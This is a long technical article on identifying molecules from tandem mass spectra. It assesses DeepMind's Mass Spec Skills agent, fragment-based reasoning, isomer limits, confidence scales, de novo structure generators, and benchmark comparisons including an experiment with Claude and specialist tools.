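This happens because a bond-breaking program can generate so many pieces. A molecule of this size has roughly 30 bonds, so there are more than 4,000 ways to cut three of them, and each resulting piece can gain or lose hydrogens. The program needs only one piece with the right mass for each peak. All 845 candidates contain the same atoms, and many of them probably share large parts of their structure, so a wrong candidate will often have a suitable piece somewhere. High coverage is therefore a reason to keep a candidate on the list, but it is weak evidence that the candidate is better than the others.

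The agent next asked how the fragments could have formed. The fragments at m/z 162.1037 and 232.0283 were especially informative. Their masses fit C9H12N3 and C11H7ClN3O and add up to exactly one proton less than the precursor at 395.1393, so they are very likely the two halves of the molecule. The heavier half then lost hydrogen chloride and isocyanic acid.

This pattern suggests a urea group, a carbon–oxygen double bond with a nitrogen on each side. When one of the carbon–nitrogen bonds breaks, one half of the molecule keeps the carbon and oxygen as an isocyanate, which can then leave as isocyanic acid. According to 网易, a structure without the urea link can't reasonably explain that loss, even if a program can find pieces with the right masses. Checking the functional groups and their connections left five candidates, all with a urea link but with the groups attached in different positions.

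The agent used other fragments to choose among the five candidates. 网易 doesn't identify those fragments, which a chemist reviewing the result would want to see first.

According to 网易, Gemini interprets how the pieces of evidence relate, but the article attributes the urea argument only to "the system", so the skill's instructions may have prompted it. MetFrag's score doesn't include this kind of reasoning, which also rules out theobromine in the tea example.

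Arguments from mechanism can also go wrong. Ureas lose isocyanic acid, but so do some simple amides, and theobromine loses it from its ring. Atoms can rearrange as an ion breaks up, and *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules* notes that both rule-based and combinatorial programs handle such rearrangements poorly. If Gemini wrongly treats a reaction as impossible, it may discard the right structure and give a convincing reason for doing so.

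The final check with RDKit doesn't catch this kind of mistake. RDKit confirms that the proposed structure is chemically valid and has the right exact mass and formula. The check would catch a SMILES string with a missing atom, but all 845 candidates have the same formula and would pass.

A better safeguard is evidence that doesn't come from the fragments, such as the time a molecule takes to pass through the chromatography column. Ruttkies, Schymanski and colleagues introduced this feature to MetFrag in *MetFrag relaunched* (2016), and *AI redefines mass spectrometry chemicals identification* explains how it works. The user supplies the times of some known compounds measured with the same method. MetFrag relates these to each compound's predicted preference for oil over water, estimates a time for every candidate and lowers the scores of candidates whose estimates are far from the measured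 time. The article reports that adding this information increased the number of correct first choices many times over.

A chemist can do some of the checking by asking the agent to make the same list for each leading candidate. The list should include the bonds that must break to explain each major peak, the peaks that remain unexplained, and any strong peak the candidate should have produced but didn't. In the tea example, it would show that theobromine should have produced a peak at 138.0662, which is missing from the spectrum. For theophylline and paraxanthine, the same two bonds would break to give the main fragment, and neither would have a major peak missing.

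## Isomers and unrecorded molecules that a spectrum cannot settle

Theophylline and paraxanthine are still tied because both have the right formula and explain all three fragments. Such ties fall under the limits that IT之家 lists for Mass Spec Skills. The tool can't distinguish mirror-image molecules, or some isomers with very similar structures, from LC-MS/MS spectra (tandem mass spectra recorded after liquid chromatography) alone. It also can't find and confirm a molecule that no database contains.

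Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Molecular Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* that different isomers can give the same strong fragments, either because they share the groups that break off or because their atoms rearrange during fragmentation. If the peaks don't differ, no model, however good, can use them to tell the isomers apart. Measuring the masses more accurately only makes the formula more certain.

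### Mirror-image molecules

Some molecules exist in two forms, called enantiomers, that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. For example, most inhalers of the asthma drug salbutamol contain both forms, although only one does much to open the airways.

The two mirror-image forms of a molecule have the same bonds with the same strengths, and the gas in the collision chamber has no handedness, so both forms break in the same way. Each fragment's peak has the same m/z and height in both spectra.

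IT之家 lists retention time (how long a molecule takes to pass through the chromatography column), ion mobility and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) as measurements that can distinguish molecules when an MS/MS spectrum can't. For enantiomers, these methods work only with something handed, such as a special column packing or a handed reagent mixed with the sample. On an ordinary column, both forms come out together. *An actionable annotation scoring framework for gas chromatography-high-resolution mass spectrometry* lists enantiomers among the few cases that can stay unresolved even after a match to a pure standard.

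### Theophylline or paraxanthine

Several measurements could separate theophylline from paraxanthine.

The simplest option is to look at the minor peaks. Paraxanthine and theophylline both form an ion at m/z 96.0556 after losing methyl isocyanate and carbon monoxide, but the remaining methyl group is in a different place. In paraxanthine, it is on a nitrogen of the five-membered ring. If that nitrogen breaks away with its methyl group and the carbon next to it, the ion loses C2H3N (41.0265 daltons) and leaves a fragment at m/z 55.0291. To produce a fragment of the same mass, the theophylline ion would have to break the carbon–carbon double bond that the two rings shared. In theory, a clear peak at m/z 55.0291 would therefore favour paraxanthine.

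The example spectrum has no such peak, which slightly favours theophylline. The evidence is weak because the collisions may have been too gentle to make the fragment, and some methods don't record ions that light. Repeating the measurement at several collision energies would help. Yu and colleagues note that weak peaks and measurements at extra collision energies can distinguish two structures even when they hardly change the overall similarity score.

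Retention time is usually more convincing, if the chemist has pure samples of both compounds. Suppose, with invented times, that theophylline leaves the column after 6.42 minutes, paraxanthine after 6.18 and the unknown after 6.41. If repeat runs vary by only 0.03 minutes, the unknown matches theophylline. The two compounds come out close together on many common columns, so the chemist may first have to adjust the method. A predicted retention time, like those MetFrag can use, would probably not be accurate enough to tell them apart.

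Ion mobility instruments pull ions through a gas and time them. A compact ion hits fewer gas molecules than a spread-out one and arrives sooner, so the instrument can separate ions that have the same m/z but different shapes. Moving one methyl group from one nitrogen to another changes the shape very little, so ion mobility is probably the least promising choice for this pair.

NMR can distinguish paraxanthine from theophylline directly. It measures how the hydrogen atoms in a sample respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field, which depends on the atoms around them. In these compounds, a methyl group on the five-membered ring gives a signal at about 3.9 ppm, and one on the six-membered ring gives a signal between roughly 3.2 and 3.6 ppm. (This ppm is unrelated to the ppm used for mass tolerance.) Paraxanthine should therefore have one methyl signal in each region, and theophylline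 should have both in the lower one. However, NMR needs far more material than mass spectrometry, and the chemist has to purify it first.

A chemist would probably buy both theophylline and paraxanthine, which suppliers stock, and run them under the same conditions as the extract. If they ran only theophylline, a match wouldn't rule out paraxanthine, because the method might not separate the two. As a further check, they could add a little pure theophylline to the extract and run it again. If the unknown's peak grows without splitting or widening, the unknown is very likely theophylline.

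Yu and colleagues recommend reporting all the remaining candidates and choosing the next measurement to address the open question. For the tea extract, a good report would name both molecules and say that the position of one methyl group is unresolved.

### Five levels of confidence

Chemists often report how sure they are of an identification on a five-level scale that Schymanski and colleagues proposed in 2014. *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants* calls it the most widely adopted framework for doing so. The launch coverage doesn't mention the scale, so the last column below is inferred from the kinds of evidence the agent collects.

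| Level | Evidence | What the agent could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1: confirmed structure | mass, fragments and retention time all match a reference standard | nothing until a chemist has measured the standard |
| 2a: probable structure | a clear match to a library spectrum, with no conflicting candidate | a good library match |
| 2b: probable structure | no library spectrum, but diagnostic evidence points to one structure | a database structure, if the evidence excludes its rivals |
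| 3: tentative structure | one or more candidates fit, but the evidence doesn't settle the structure | a top-ranked database structure with close rivals |
| 4: molecular formula | only one formula fits | the formula and labelled peaks of an unrecorded molecule |
| 5: exact mass | the mass alone | a precursor without a settled formula |

The tea example is at level 3. *Transformation-Aware Molecular Networking for Interpretation of Untargeted LC–HRMS Data* puts drug metabolites at that level when the position of a group is unclear, as it is for theophylline and paraxanthine. Even a library match with a cosine of 0.96 would stay at level 3 if paraxanthine scored 0.95, because level 2a requires that no other candidate conflicts with the match.

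The spectrum with 845 candidates is harder to classify. It would qualify for level 2b if the last fragments really excluded four of the five remaining structures, but it is unclear which fragments those were, so level 3 is the safer classification.

*Identification of Emerging Organic Pollutants in Aquatic Environments Under the Omics-Based Framework* stresses the difference between levels 2a and 2b because a measured reference spectrum is stronger evidence than plausible reasoning about fragments. Mass Spec Skills should help most where no reference spectrum exists, so most of its new identifications can reach level 2b at best.

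Laboratories also use different criteria for assigning confidence levels. *Comprehensive HRMS Chemical Characterization of Pomegranate-Based Antioxidant Drinks* assigns level 2a to library matches above 0.7 and level 3 to structures supported by MetFrag or CFM-ID, unless diagnostic fragments raise those structures to 2b. In *Untargeted plasma metabolomics and risk of colorectal cancer*, a compound reached level 3 if MetFrag and SIRIUS both predicted it for most of the relevant spectra. If only one program did, the researchers compared the spectra by eye and chose level 3 or 4. A level in an agent's report would therefore be hard to interpret without the criteria used to assign it.

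### Why a reference standard is stronger evidence

A fragment check shows that a candidate could have produced the measured peaks. Many wrong candidates could have too, as the structures that explained 97.7% of the signal show. A reference standard run on the same instrument shows which peaks the molecule actually produces and how tall they are. It also provides a retention time, which doesn't depend on how the molecule breaks.

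Yu and colleagues warn that agreement between two programs' predictions isn't independent confirmation if the programs share training data or chemical assumptions. If MetFrag and Gemini both identify a molecule as theophylline, they may agree only because both used the same three peaks.

How much this matters depends on the use. Metabolomics researchers routinely publish tentative structures. In forensic toxicology, according to Yu and colleagues, the minimum criteria include comparison with a reference material under the same conditions. Drug companies usually confirm an impurity's structure by making or isolating the impurity. In such cases, the agent could suggest which standard to buy, but its report couldn't replace the standard.

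### Estimating the chance that the top answer is wrong

Chemists can't buy a standard for every signal in a study, so it helps to know which identifications are most likely to be correct. The matching programs' scores don't measure that likelihood directly. A cosine of 0.90, for example, doesn't mean a 90% chance that the identification is correct.

COSMIC, a confidence score available in SIRIUS, estimates how far to trust the top-ranked structure. It works roughly like this:

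1. CSI:FingerID ranks the database structures for a spectrum.
2. COSMIC takes the top-ranked structure and measures several things about the result. These include its score, its lead over the runner-up and how much of the signal the fragmentation tree explains.
3. It also estimates how often a wrong structure would score as well by chance, using the scores of other candidates from PubChem.
4. A classifier trained on spectra with known answers combines these measurements into one number between 0 and 1. The developers fixed the direction of each effect, so that a larger lead, for instance, can't reduce the confidence.

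The number is most useful for sorting a large set of results. Suppose a laboratory tries COSMIC on 1,000 spectra of compounds it already knows and gets these **invented results**:

| Confidence cutoff | Answers kept | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| none | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The false discovery rate is the share of wrong answers among those kept. A laboratory that can tolerate one error in 20 would use the cutoff of 0.8 and treat the other 900 spectra as unidentified. A confidence of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. Yu and colleagues call a score a "calibrated probability" only if tests on independent data show that it matches how often the answers are correct.

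Another way to estimate the rate is to add decoys, which are made-up spectra or structures known to be wrong. If the search includes as many decoys as real entries and five decoys pass the cutoff, about five of the real entries that pass are probably wrong.

CSI:FingerID would probably give theophylline and paraxanthine nearly equal scores for the tea spectrum. Whichever ranked first, COSMIC should give it a low confidence because its lead would be small. The chemist still couldn't tell which of the two it was, but would know not to rely on the top match.

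The agent already runs SIRIUS for formulas, so it could in principle use COSMIC, but none of the launch coverage describes a tested error estimate in the agent's reports. If Gemini calls a structure "very likely", a chemist would have to test the agent on known compounds to find out how often such identifications are wrong.

### When no database has the molecule

According to 杨, when a molecule isn't in any database, the agent can give a formula, annotate the peaks, and identify the parts of the structure that the fragments support.

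If nobody had ever recorded theophylline, the agent could still report its formula and the loss of methyl isocyanate. A chemist who suspected a xanthine could then draw the few structures that fit. CANOPUS, a program that predicts a compound's chemical class instead of its exact structure, would also help.

The database search would still return paraxanthine, which would still be in PubChem and explains all three fragments. It would probably rank first, and the fragment scores wouldn't reveal the mistake. Yu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of database searches. If the true structure is missing, even a candidate that ranks clearly ahead of the others may only be the most similar molecule in the database.

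To avoid such errors, an agent has to abstain from reporting a structure when none has enough support. 杨 and IT之家 describe what Mass Spec Skills returns for an unrecorded molecule, but not how the agent decides that a molecule is unrecorded, which is the difficult part. Neither article gives a cutoff for abstaining or a test of how often the agent abstains correctly. DeepMind's accuracy test could not have measured this because all its compounds had PubChem entries.

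A laboratory can test how the agent handles unrecorded molecules by removing a known compound from the candidate list, giving the agent that compound's spectrum, and checking whether it stops at the formula or names an isomer. Twenty or thirty such trials would show roughly how often it confidently names the wrong molecule.

### Generating structures instead of looking them up

De novo generation proposes a structure directly from the spectrum, so the molecule doesn't have to be in a database. *MS-GPT* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a new method of this kind.

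MS-GPT first uses an existing program called MIST to predict a molecular fingerprint from the spectrum and molecular formula, as CSI:FingerID does. A language model then writes molecules that fit the fingerprint and the formula. It learned to do this from about 100 million structures, without any spectra, which is a large advantage because structures are much more plentiful than labelled spectra. It writes the molecules in SAFE, a text notation similar to SMILES that keeps rings and other pieces of a molecule together.

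Passing the features from one part to the other is difficult because the language model was trained on exact fingerprints, in which each feature is either present or absent, while MIST predicts a probability for each feature. Earlier methods usually choose one cutoff, such as 0.5, and count every feature above it as present, so they treat a feature at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99.

Here is how that could go wrong for theophylline, with **invented probabilities**:

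| Feature | Probability | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| methyl on nitrogen 1 | 0.90 | present | present | present |
| methyl on nitrogen 3 | 0.55 | present | present | absent |
| methyl on nitrogen 7 | 0.45 | present | absent | absent |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the features describe theophylline, so the model is unlikely to generate paraxanthine. At 0.4, they describe three methyl groups, one too many for a xanthine with this formula, so the model has to drop one. At 0.6, only one methyl group has a fixed position, and the model has to place the other. Using all three cutoffs makes it more likely that both theophylline and paraxanthine appear in the results.

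MS-GPT does this with 20 cutoffs. Zhao and colleagues chose the range so that the number of features present would be close to the average for real molecules, with some lists shorter and some longer. In effect, the method averages over the cutoffs:

P(structure | spectrum, formula) ≈ (1/20) × Σ P(structure | featuresᵢ, formula)

Here, featuresᵢ is the list of features above cutoff i. The model generates five structures for each list, or 100 in total. The software then merges duplicates and ranks the remaining structures by whether they have the right formula, how often the model generated them and how well they fit the predicted features. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small add-on that helps the model handle MIST's typical errors.

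They tested MS-GPT on two public collections of spectra, NPLIB1 and the MassSpecGym benchmark. The table gives the percentage of spectra for which the right structure came first or appeared in the top ten, along with the results for FRIGID, the best earlier method:

| Dataset | MS-GPT, first | MS-GPT, top ten | FRIGID, first | FRIGID, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPLIB1 | 17.1 | 27.6 | 14.2 | 25.3 |
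| MassSpecGym | 10.2 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 |

NPLIB1 is easier because its test molecules resemble those in the training spectra. MassSpecGym separates dissimilar test and training molecules, so it is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar molecules. The first answer there was correct for about one spectrum in ten. In their review, Yu and colleagues give MS-GPT a much higher first-answer accuracy on MassSpecGym, 23.9%. They may have copied the wrong number, because Zhao and colleagues report 23.9% as the top-ten result on NPLIB1 for a version without the add-on.

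Using several cutoffs helped. Without the add-on, MS-GPT had the right structure in its top ten for 23.9% of NPLIB1 spectra, compared with 17.8% for the best single cutoff. Its top answer was at least a close relative of the right molecule for 53.6% of NPLIB1 spectra, so even a wrong answer could still suggest a compound class. But for 69% of spectra, the right structure was not among the 100 that the model generated, so better ranking alone couldn't have found it.

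All of these results assume a known formula. MS-GPT's 10.2% accuracy on MassSpecGym would fall to about 8% if the formulas were only as reliable as SIRIUS 3's top-ranked formulas in Böcker and Dührkop's test, and if formula errors were unrelated to MS-GPT's other errors. Accuracy on MassSpecGym was also lower for molecules with no close relative of the same formula among the 100 million training structures, as is more likely for truly new molecules.

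Extra information about the structure can help a generator much more than a better model does. Yu and colleagues cite MADGEN, which first chooses a scaffold, the molecule's central framework, and then builds the rest around it. On MassSpecGym, it got 1.3% of structures right with the scaffolds it chose and 10.5% when the researchers supplied the correct ones. A chemist looking for a breakdown product of a known drug often already has such information. If the scaffold is wrong, however, the generator will produce wrong structures that are still valid molecules and seem to fit.

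Mass Spec Skills isn't reported to include a generator. 网易's list of the agent's programs has none, and the partial results that 杨 and IT之家 describe for unrecorded molecules don't include a complete structure. A laboratory could try to add a generator as a skill, such as MS-GPT, whose code and trained models are public. Some other mass spectrometry agents already use generators.

A generated structure would still be tentative, at level 3 or lower. It might already be known, because a molecule missing from one database may be in another. If it is new, no supplier will have a reference standard, so a chemist would have to synthesise the molecule and compare it with the unknown, or isolate enough of the unknown for NMR.

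## DeepMind's accuracy test and how it compares with other retrieval results

DeepMind tested three Gemini models on 100 spectra of known compounds. With web access and Mass Spec Skills, all three identified about 97% of them. The best published retrieval programs rank the right structure first for only about half of the spectra in standard benchmarks, but the tasks differ. Every compound in DeepMind's test already had a public reference spectrum, and the agent normally searches the collection that the test spectra came from.

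### How the test worked

The spectra came from the Enamine REAL MS/MS collection, which MoNA hosts. REAL is the chemical supplier Enamine's catalogue of compounds it can make to order by joining stock building blocks. The test molecules were therefore synthetic and drug-like, unlike most molecules in a leaf extract.

DeepMind's test, as EconoTimes describes it, left out spectra with too few useful fragments. Each model had three attempts at each spectrum, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the right structure. An attempt that took more than an hour counted as a failure, but DeepMind excluded attempts that failed because of temporary infrastructure or quota errors.

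Each model worked under three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the lightweight model, and the other two are Google's frontier models.

| Model | No web, no skills | Restricted web only | Web and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 4% | under 25% | about 97% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 4% | about 67–75% | about 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | under 4% | about 67–75% | about 97% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the compounds are obscure. A language model's training data includes a lot about theophylline but probably almost nothing about a particular made-to-order molecule. Working out the formula wouldn't have helped much. PubChem had 845 structures for the formula in DeepMind's worked example, so a random choice among them would be right about 0.1% of the time.

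The skills account for only part of the jump from 4% to 97% in IT之家's headline. For the two frontier models, Argon and Carbon, web access alone added more than 60 percentage points, and the skills added another 22 to 30. The skills helped Flash, the weakest model, the most, adding more than 70 points. Flash with the skills did better than either frontier model with only web access.

It is unclear how DeepMind restricted web access. If the restrictions blocked some spectral libraries, the models without skills may have lacked data as well as instructions. 网易 reports that these models often made mistakes when searching for spectra and processing data, which suggests that they could reach at least some libraries.

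### How many tokens the skills saved

The skills also reduced the number of tokens the models generated. Tokens are pieces of words, and developers usually pay by the token. Compared with web access alone, the skills cut the tokens generated per attempt nearly fourfold for Flash, by half for Argon and by almost a fifth for Carbon.

A likely reason is that a model without skills has to find out how each database works, write its own code and fix the errors. Flash probably used many tokens on code that failed. With the skills, it could run a finished script with one command.

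The token savings look larger per correct answer, because the models also made fewer mistakes with the skills. Suppose Flash used 40,000 tokens per attempt with only the web and 10,000 with the skills. These totals are invented, but their ratio is close to the reported one. Flash's accuracy with only the web was at most 25%, so each correct answer would have taken at least 160,000 tokens. With the skills, its accuracy was 97%, so each would have taken about 10,300, less than a fifteenth as many. The same calculation gives a saving of nearly threefold for Argon and a little under twofold for Carbon.

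These figures cover only the text the models generated. Skills also add to a model's input, including instruction files and program output, and providers usually charge for that too, though at a lower rate. The total cost saving could therefore be smaller.

### Whether the answers were in the searched library

The most important missing detail is whether DeepMind removed the test spectra from the libraries the agent searched. According to 网易, the agent normally starts by searching GNPS and MoNA, so any test spectrum still in MoNA would have matched its own copy with a cosine similarity of 1.

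None of the launch coverage mentions any such removal. 网易 points out that the compounds had public reference spectra and concludes that the test mainly measures how well the agent finds, identifies and verifies known molecules. If so, the 97% score is evidence that the agent can clean a spectrum, run a library search and report the result correctly. Those abilities are useful, but they aren't the hard part of identifying an unknown molecule.

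The score also suggests that the identifications relied on library matches. Several isomers often fit the fragments equally well, as theophylline and paraxanthine did. A program that had to work out all 100 structures from their fragments would probably have missed more than three because of such ties.

The agent could score 97% even if it were mediocre at working out structures. If library matching correctly identified 95 of the 100 spectra and the agent worked out two or three of the other five, the total would be 97 or 98.

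To keep the agent from looking up the answers, DeepMind would have had to remove every record of each test compound from every library the agent could reach, for example by matching the first block of the InChIKey. Removing only the 100 test spectra would not have been enough, because a library often holds several spectra of the same compound and other libraries may have copies. DeepMind would also have had to stop the agent from finding the original collection on the web.

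Two further runs would show where the 97% comes from:

- **Library search without Gemini.** A short script could clean each spectrum with matchms, search MoNA and report the best match. If it also scored about 97%, the language model would have added convenience but little accuracy.
- **Gemini without library search.** The agent would have to use the formula, the PubChem candidates and the fragments. The result would be a much better guide to how the plugin performs on molecules that have a database entry but no reference spectrum, which are the ones it is meant to help with.

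### Other details that affect the 97%

The coverage describes the input as a peak list, which suggests that the models had to work out the formula themselves. It doesn't mention whether they also received the precursor's m/z, its adduct or the collision energy. Knowing the formula would make a structure search much easier. An agent can try several formulas, but even SIRIUS sometimes ranks a wrong one first. An accuracy of 97% would therefore be remarkable if every answer depended on working out the formula, but an agent that finds a library match doesn't need to do so.

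**The three attempts.** The result also depends on how DeepMind combined them. If it averaged all the attempts, 97% means that about 291 of 300 were correct. If one correct attempt out of three was enough, a much less reliable agent could have reached the same score. With independent attempts, an agent that is right 69% of the time gets at least one of three right with this probability:

1 − 0.31³ = 0.97

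If DeepMind took the majority answer, an agent that is right 90% of the time would also score about 97%. DeepMind most likely averaged the results instead, because EconoTimes gives the web-only errors as shares of attempts. A chemist would normally run the agent once per spectrum, so the average is the relevant figure.

If DeepMind counted an answer as an exact match only when it had the right mirror-image form, it would have marked some answers wrong that were as good as the data allowed. Comparing only the first blocks of the InChIKeys would accept those answers. If DeepMind used the stricter rule and many of the compounds had mirror-image forms, a score of 97% would be further evidence that the agent copied the structures from library records.

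DeepMind's test excluded spectra with few fragments. This makes sense in a test of reasoning, because nobody could identify those molecules from their peaks, but real samples contain many such spectra. If 40% of a laboratory's spectra were this poor, and the agent identified 20% of them and 97% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 66%.

A model that wrote slow code or tried many websites could reach the time limit before finding the right answer. Some of the web-only failures, especially Flash's, may therefore be due to slowness rather than bad chemistry. The coverage doesn't include the number of failures caused by the limit.

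For 97 correct answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 92% to 99%. Repeating each spectrum three times shows how consistent the agent is, but doesn't add more molecules to the test. The test has enough spectra to show that the skills helped, but too few to detect a difference of one or two percentage points between the models.

### Why the three models score the same

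Once the skills are installed, all three models run the same programs. If Flash and Carbon search the same library with the same peaks and tolerance, they get the same list of matches. Carbon may have more chemistry knowledge, but reporting a match with a cosine score of 0.99 doesn't require it.

All three models still have to open the right skill, enter the peaks correctly and read the output, but these tasks are easy for them. The remaining errors may come mostly from problems in the data, such as a noisy spectrum or a missing record, which would affect every model.

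With only web access, each model had to plan the search and write the software itself, and the frontier models were far better at this. Models with the skills didn't have to do either, which removed most of the frontier models' advantage.

The equal scores are useful to a laboratory with thousands of routine spectra, because a small model is usually cheaper to run. But all three scores are close to the maximum, so the test has little room to show whether Carbon is better than Flash at interpreting spectra. A harder test, such as choosing among isomers that have no reference spectra, might show a difference, because a weaker model might miss arguments like the one about the urea group in DeepMind's worked example.

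### The retrieval task in MassSpecGym

MassSpecGym, the collection that Bushuiev and colleagues released in 2024, is also a benchmark. Its three tasks are generating a structure from a spectrum, predicting a spectrum from a structure, and retrieval, in which a program ranks up to 256 candidate structures for a given spectrum. The candidates always include the right structure.

The usual score is the hit rate at k, the share of spectra for which the right structure is among the top k candidates. Choosing at random from 256 candidates would give a 0.4% hit rate at 1. In the standard version, the candidates have about the same mass as the right molecule. Another version uses only candidates with the same formula as the right molecule, which removes those that are easiest to reject.

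Bushuiev and colleagues also kept close relatives of the training molecules out of the test. Otherwise a program could, for example, learn that caffeine loses methyl isocyanate and apply this directly to theophylline.

The table compares DeepMind's result with those of two programs from earlier sections. MS-AGG combines the scores of several retrieval methods, and MS-GPT generates structures without a candidate list.

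| Test | What the program has to choose from | Right structure first |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Spec Skills, 100 MoNA spectra | whatever it finds in libraries and databases | about 97% |
| MS-AGG, MassSpecGym | up to 256 structures of similar mass | 52.5% |
| MS-AGG, MassSpecGym | up to 256 structures with the same formula | 47.0% |
| MS-AGG, Spectraverse | up to 32,280 PubChem structures with the same formula | 41.7% |
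| MS-GPT, MassSpecGym | no list, but a known formula | 10.2% |

The Spectraverse test is probably the closest to the agent's task when a library search fails, because the candidates were PubChem structures with the right formula and MS-AGG had no reference spectrum of the right molecule.

### What could account for the gap

The largest difference is very likely that the agent could search a library for a reference spectrum of the right molecule, while the benchmarked programs had to infer how a structure relates to a spectrum they had never seen. If DeepMind left the test spectra in the library, the two kinds of test measure different abilities, and the gap of 45 percentage points or more does not show which method is better at working out structures.

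The choice of spectra probably also helped the agent. Molecules made by joining building blocks often break at the joins, as the urea in DeepMind's example did, which gives fragments that are easy to interpret. Natural products with several fused rings tend to break in less obvious ways. DeepMind also left out the spectra with the fewest fragments.

In other respects, the agent's task was harder. It did not start with a short list that was sure to contain the answer. Without a library match, a mistake about the adduct or the formula could remove the right structure from the candidates. Benchmarks usually skip some of this work. MSAlign, for example, takes the neutral mass as known. Retrieval scores therefore overstate how well the same programs would do on raw laboratory data.

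Part of the gap may also come from how developers train retrieval programs. Many programs learn to predict a molecule's structural features as accurately as possible, but the benchmark only counts whether the right candidate comes first. These goals can conflict. Suppose two isomers share 98 of 100 features:

- Program A predicts 90 features correctly, including the two that differ between the isomers. Its ten errors count equally against both candidates, so it ranks the right one first.
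- Program B predicts 98 features correctly but gets the two that differ wrong. It is more accurate overall, yet it ranks the wrong isomer first.

Training a program to rank candidates for the same spectrum avoids this problem, because features that all the candidates share no longer matter. MS-AGG does this when it combines the scores, but it can't recover information that none of its inputs contain.

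### How to compare the agent with other programs

Testing the agent on MassSpecGym would not give a fair comparison unless DeepMind also blocked the libraries. Bushuiev and colleagues built the benchmark from public spectra, so an agent with web access could look up many of the answers. Old identification contests have the same problem if their organisers have since published the solutions.

A laboratory could avoid the problem by buying 50 compounds that have PubChem entries but no public spectra, measuring their spectra, and giving the agent the peak lists without the names. The laboratory could then run SIRIUS or another retrieval program on the same spectra with the same PubChem candidates.

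If the agent identified 25 of the 50 in such a test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%. That interval is too wide to show whether the agent beats MS-AGG, but it would rule out an accuracy of 97% on compounds like these.

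## Experiments on language models with and without mass spectrometry tools

DeepMind's result doesn't show how well an agent does when it can't look up a reference spectrum. In *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Asher, Stienstra and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They gave the model 100 spectra but no internet access, spectral library or structure database, then added specialist programs one at a time. The team works for Matterworks, a Massachusetts company that develops AI models for mass spectrometry.

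An earlier success with NMR prompted the experiment. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 15 NMR problems without tools, giving the published structure in at least two of three attempts on each. The compounds came from preprints newer than the model's training data, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. But an NMR signal depends mostly on nearby atoms, which lets a chemist work out a molecule piece by piece. Fragmentation depends on the whole ion, and atoms can rearrange along the way, so skill with NMR might not carry over to mass spectra.

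### Well-documented and undocumented compounds

The spectra came from MassSpecGym's test set. Half belong to compounds with a common name and at least 100 linked articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. The other half belong to compounds with no linked articles and only a systematic chemical name. Claude's training data probably contains a great deal about the first group, where theophylline would belong, and very little about the second.

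Asher and colleagues picked the 50 undocumented compounds at random. They paired each with the well-documented compound closest to it in precursor m/z and number of fragments, and matched the adduct in 48 pairs and the instrument type in 41. Neither group is therefore likely to have had much easier spectra than the other, although the collision energies differed somewhat. The team left out spectra with fewer than four fragments, which would have excluded the theophylline example.

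For each spectrum, Claude received the peaks, the precursor's m/z, the instrument type, any recorded collision energy and the correct molecular formula. It returned five ranked structures. The main score uses only the top-ranked structure, which counts as correct if the first block of its InChIKey matches that of the true structure.

### What each tool added

The simplest tool assigned a formula to each peak, as in the second column of the theophylline table. GLACIER, a simulation program, predicted the spectrum of any structure Claude gave it. A de novo generator generated candidate structures directly from the spectrum. The team tried three generators: FRIGID and MS-GPT, which are public, and Matterworks' own LSM-GEN.

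The table gives the percentage of spectra for which the first answer was correct. Each run with a generator also included peak annotation and spectrum simulation.

| Set-up | Well documented | Undocumented | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 52 | 2 | 27 |
| Claude with peak annotation | 62 | 2 | 32 |
| Claude with annotation and simulation | 56 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude with FRIGID | 68 | 12 | 40 |
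| Claude with MS-GPT | 86 | 26 | 56 |
| Claude with LSM-GEN | 80 | 38 | 59 |
| FRIGID alone | 24 | 6 | 15 |
| MS-GPT alone | 48 | 18 | 33 |
| LSM-GEN alone | 60 | 32 | 46 |

Without tools, Claude identified 26 of the 50 well-documented compounds and one of the undocumented ones. Some of the undocumented compounds could be identified from their spectra, since LSM-GEN alone identified 16 of them.

Peak annotation and simulation made no difference on the undocumented half. Both help to test a structure that Claude has already proposed, but neither produces a new one. If Claude never proposes theophylline, an accurate simulation of theobromine only shows that theobromine is wrong. On the well-documented half, annotation added five correct answers and simulation then lost three of them. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

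Without tools, Claude also used up its allowance of 64,000 tokens on 54% of the undocumented spectra, and the software then had to prompt it for an answer. It spent much of that allowance listing candidates from memory and rejecting them. With LSM-GEN, it ran out of tokens on only 6% of these spectra.

MS-GPT did better here than the 10.2% that Zhao and colleagues reported for it on MassSpecGym. Half of these compounds are well documented, compared with about 9% of the full test set, and MS-GPT generated 2,000 structures per spectrum instead of 100. Asher and colleagues also cite 23.9% as the best published result on MassSpecGym. Yu and colleagues' review gives the same figure, so it may not be a copying mistake.

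### Recall or reasoning from the spectrum

A model can name a compound by recalling it or by working out the structure from the peaks. Given the formula C7H8N4O2, for example, Claude could answer "theophylline" without considering any fragments and would often be right. Asher and colleagues conclude that recall explains most of Claude's unaided success, because its accuracy depended heavily on how much people had written about a compound. They didn't run Claude with the formula alone, which would have shown how many of the 26 well-documented compounds it could name without the spectrum.

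Claude may have memorised some spectra too. The PubChem pages for 31 of the 100 compounds list the strongest peaks of a measured spectrum as text. Claude alone identified 61% of these compounds but only 12% of the other 69. The generators did about equally well on both groups, so the 31 spectra probably weren't easier to interpret.

Memorised peaks can't fully explain Claude's results, because it still identified 32% of the well-documented compounds whose PubChem pages list no peaks. The percentages also imply that the one undocumented compound it identified did have peaks listed on its page, so Claude identified none of the compounds that had neither published articles nor listed peaks.

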